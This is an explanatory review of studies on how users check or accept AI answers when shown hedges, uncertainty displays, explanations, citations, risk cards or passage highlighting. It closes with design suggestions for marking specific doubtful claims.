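*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied 368,644 replies to checkable answers in chat logs that users had shared. A language model sorted the replies into accepting, checking (asking for evidence or confirmation) and challenging (disputing the answer or offering another). Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers.

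The ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher after hedged answers than after unhedged ones, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. In conversations that began with a request for technical help, the checking ratio was 8% higher and the challenging ratio was 14% lower. Hedges in those conversations seem to go with asking rather than arguing, but the differences are small, and assistants may hedge on harder questions that users would have queried anyway. Biswas and Lin had no measure of what users knew, and their logs don't show what users looked up elsewhere, so a patient who phoned a pharmacist and then carried on chatting would count as accepting.

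The answers gave users little to check. About 32% used words that invoked research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% included a web address. In a small audit, about a third of the detected appeals to authority were false positives. The logs may also be missing some links that users saw.

### Marking whole answers, relations or words

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether it matters which part of an answer carries the warning. They gave 192 people in the United States eight hard yes-or-no medical questions along with GPT-4o-mini's answers, four of which were correct. Participants could open the links in each answer or search the web in a panel on the same screen, and the researchers logged both activities.

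The researchers randomly assigned 48 people to each of four displays. One showed no uncertainty, and another showed a single percentage for the whole answer. The third, the relation-level display, was a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The fourth, the word-level display, shaded words in red, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability. A low probability doesn't always mean doubt about a fact, since a model can also split probability between two synonyms.

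| | No uncertainty | Whole answer | Relations | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Agreed when the AI was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Right answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often (odds ratio 1.62). Agreement rose by about six points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so accuracy didn't improve. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the marks reassured people about the surrounding text, since a reader who sees two red words in a paragraph may assume that the rest is correct.

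The relation-level diagram didn't change agreement, but it reduced checking. With the diagram, people opened links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% when they saw no uncertainty (odds ratio 0.42), and searched the web on 24.7% instead of 34.2%. The paper's odds ratio for web searches is 0.81, although these percentages imply about 0.63. People who saw the diagram were also less sure of their own answers, so greater certainty doesn't explain why they checked less.

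The researchers think the diagram replaced outside checking. One participant who saw it didn't verify the answers because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information". The diagram set out arguments on both sides, so it might have had this effect even without percentages, but no group saw it alone. People who saw the diagram searched the web about twice as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. They may mostly have skipped checks they didn't need, which would help explain why their accuracy held up.

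The researchers excluded people with medical jobs and did not measure medical knowledge, so the results describe educated laypeople. The displays used numbers and colours, so a verbal hedge might affect checking differently.

### When less checking is a good thing

When only some answers carry a warning, readers can infer that the others are safer, so they may reasonably check less. In the earlier worked example, the novice used hedges to decide which answers to check. A variation of that example keeps the same assistant but makes each check 15% as burdensome to him as an error, instead of 20%.

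Without hedges, he should now check all 100 answers, because checking them is as bad for him as 15 errors, while accepting them all would leave him with 20. With hedges, he can check only the 40 hedged answers, which is as bad as 6 errors, and accept the confident ones, 6 of which are wrong, for a total equivalent to 12 errors.

If the assistant places its 40 hedges at random and he trusts them just as much, he accepts 12 wrong answers among the unhedged ones, and his total rises to 18. Checking less spares him the equivalent of 3 errors when the hedges are informative and adds 3 when they aren't. Villavicencio and colleagues wanted to reproduce the overconfidence of real systems, so they did not select answers for the accuracy of their uncertainty figures. Checking less is risky with figures that were not selected for accuracy.

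### When the system explains its doubt

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps to tell people why a system is unsure. The experiment is also a chapter of the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. The researchers gave 208 non-experts eight claims from fact-checking websites, along with an AI's verdict on each (true or false) and its certainty as a percentage. The AI was right on half the claims.

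One group also read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, a second read an explanation of its verdict, and the third saw only a restatement of the verdict and percentage. Everyone could open two evidence documents in the same window, and then chose whether to use the verdict or "do more research".

| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
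| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |

Explaining the doubt did no better than explaining the verdict. Neither reliably changed how often people used the verdict or how well they told right verdicts from wrong ones, and both made people less likely to open all the evidence. The explanations quoted or summarised the documents, so readers may have had less need to open them, and reading less didn't detectably reduce their accuracy.

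The explanations of uncertainty may have focused too much on how the model worked to help readers. For a claim that a windmill can never generate the energy it takes to build, the AI's verdict was "false" with 31% certainty. One reason listed for more certainty was a headline denying that a professor had said this. A fragment of the same headline was listed as a reason for less certainty, because its words resembled the claim. A reader learns little about windmills from that resemblance, and some participants found explanations of this kind contradictory.

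The percentage seems to have mattered more. Participants used 62.6% of the verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty, although the AI was right equally often in both sets. The sets contained different claims, which could explain some of the gap.

All but three of the 208 participants opened at least one document. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people followed links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time, so putting the evidence next to the answer probably helps. But readers who open a document can't necessarily judge it. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants treated statistics as a sign that a document was credible. Participants also rated their familiarity with each claim, which didn't affect the results. These ratings give some measure of subject knowledge, but they are self-reported, and the sample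 contained no group of specialists.

### Hedges beside citations

A hedge might prompt people to open a citation they would otherwise trust without checking. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park, 2025) describes a pilot test of this idea in Seoul with six participants. Each answered quiz questions with help from a chatbot that was right half the time. Some of the chatbot's answers began with "I'm not sure", and the citation either supported the answer or led to an unrelated page. Participants could open the citation but not search elsewhere.

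Participants opened the citation for 70% of hedged answers and 30% of unhedged ones. In Kim and colleagues' larger experiment, people likewise reported doing more of their own searching after first-person hedges. After opening a citation, participants accepted 58% of answers with a matching source and 16% of those with an unrelated one.

Hedges had a much smaller effect on what people finally accepted. They lowered acceptance from 63.3% to 56.7% when the citation matched and from 60% to 50% when it didn't. Each percentage is based on 60 decisions, so the first drop is four decisions and the second is six. The apparent extra benefit for mismatched citations is therefore a difference of two decisions.

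The percentages are also hard to reconcile. If they are shares of all the decisions, participants who did not open the citation accepted about 99% of the answers with unrelated sources but only about 62% of those with matching ones, even though they had no obvious way to tell which was which. The paper doesn't separate acceptance of right answers from acceptance of wrong ones, so we can't tell from it whether the extra checking made people more accurate. Sohn and colleagues chose questions whose answers participants were unlikely to know, so they didn't compare different levels of knowledge.

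### Specific risks instead of a general disclaimer

The disclaimer "AI can make mistakes" is too general for readers to know what kind of mistake to expect. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 500 US adults that compared this disclaimer with a set of cards about particular risks. Each card had a description of a risk, an example of a health conversation and an explanation of what was wrong with the AI's reply. Some participants got cards on risks specific to health, and some also got cards on how language models work.

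The cards lowered trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5 (d = −0.45, a moderate effect), and health-specific risks lowered it more than general ones. But people became no more confident about deciding when to rely on AI. Their average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 with the disclaimer, a difference that could be due to chance.

Many participants commented that people should verify important information, but they rarely mentioned what they would verify or how. Someone who reads "language models can invent drug interactions" knows to be careful with drug questions, but still has to find a reliable list of interactions and understand it. The cards reduced people's preference for AI over ordinary web search for medical questions, which suggests that some would take those questions elsewhere.

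Zhou, Tu and colleagues tested participants' knowledge of AI with two questions but did not measure their medical knowledge. In an exploratory analysis, participants who scored higher became more confident in their decisions after reading the cards, while those who scored lower lost more trust without gaining confidence. The researchers didn't observe any checking or ask people to tell right answers from wrong ones, so the drop in trust may or may not have been an improvement.

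### Helping readers find doubtful passages

When a hedge applies to a long answer, the reader has to work out which sentence is doubtful. Mei and colleagues built U-Lens, a tool that highlights particular words, sentences and connections between them. It ranks these passages by how likely they are to be wrong, describes the possible error, such as confusing two places, and suggests how to check it.

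The researchers tested U-Lens on 18 people aged 18 to 26, who had to review AI-written texts before passing them to a teammate. Each person reviewed one text with U-Lens and another with a simpler display, which labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. They could check only five passages per text.

With U-Lens, participants wasted an average of 0.13 of their five checks on passages without an error, compared with 1.75 with the labels. They also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. Because both displays scored sentences with the same method, much of the gain probably came from the ranking, the finer marks and the explanations.

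People who checked a faulty passage didn't always recognise the fault. They judged 72.5% of the checked passages correctly with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, a difference that could be due to chance. Almost every passage they checked with U-Lens contained an error, so someone who called them all wrong without looking anything up would have scored about 97%.

U-Lens also drew attention away from text it didn't mark. One participant said there was "no way" they would verify an unmarked sentence, and another hadn't read the unmarked text very carefully. This is the same danger as with the red words in the medical experiment, and it grows as the tool misses more errors.

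Participants rated their familiarity with the topics at an average of 2.3 out of 7, but the researchers did not compare more and less knowledgeable readers. One participant valued U-Lens on an unfamiliar astronomy topic because they didn't know what was worth checking. Readers can tell U-Lens how much they know, and it gives beginners more background and experts more detail about evidence. The study did not test whether this adjustment helps.

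### Displays for readers who can and can't check

None of these experiments compared people who knew the subject with people who didn't, so any advice about which display suits which reader is partly inference.

When a reader can check the content, the best-supported choice is for the assistant to mark a specific claim and say how it might be wrong. A haematologist has to check every sentence of a long answer that opens with "I'm not sure, but", whereas "I'm not sure whether this applies to a single dose" directs her to one fact she may be able to settle from memory. The evidence that such marks save effort comes from young people reading about mostly unfamiliar topics, so the benefit to specialists is an inference. Specialists might also be less likely to miss errors in unmarked text, since they can notice mistakes in their own field without a warning.

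A first-person hedge has the most direct support as a way to prompt readers to look further when they can't check an answer from memory, though that support comes from self-reports and a six-person pilot. The hedge should probably appear beside the passage that the answer depends on, because people readily opened evidence in the same window. If the reader can't judge that passage, the assistant could name someone who can, as in "A pharmacist can check this against your other medicines." Naming someone is also an inference. Participants in the risk experiment had trouble saying how they would verify an answer, and this would address that problem, but the experiment didn't test it.

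The evidence for using shaded words or diagrams with percentages is weaker for both novices and experts. Before using either format, a developer should show that the unmarked parts of an answer are reliable enough for people to leave unchecked.
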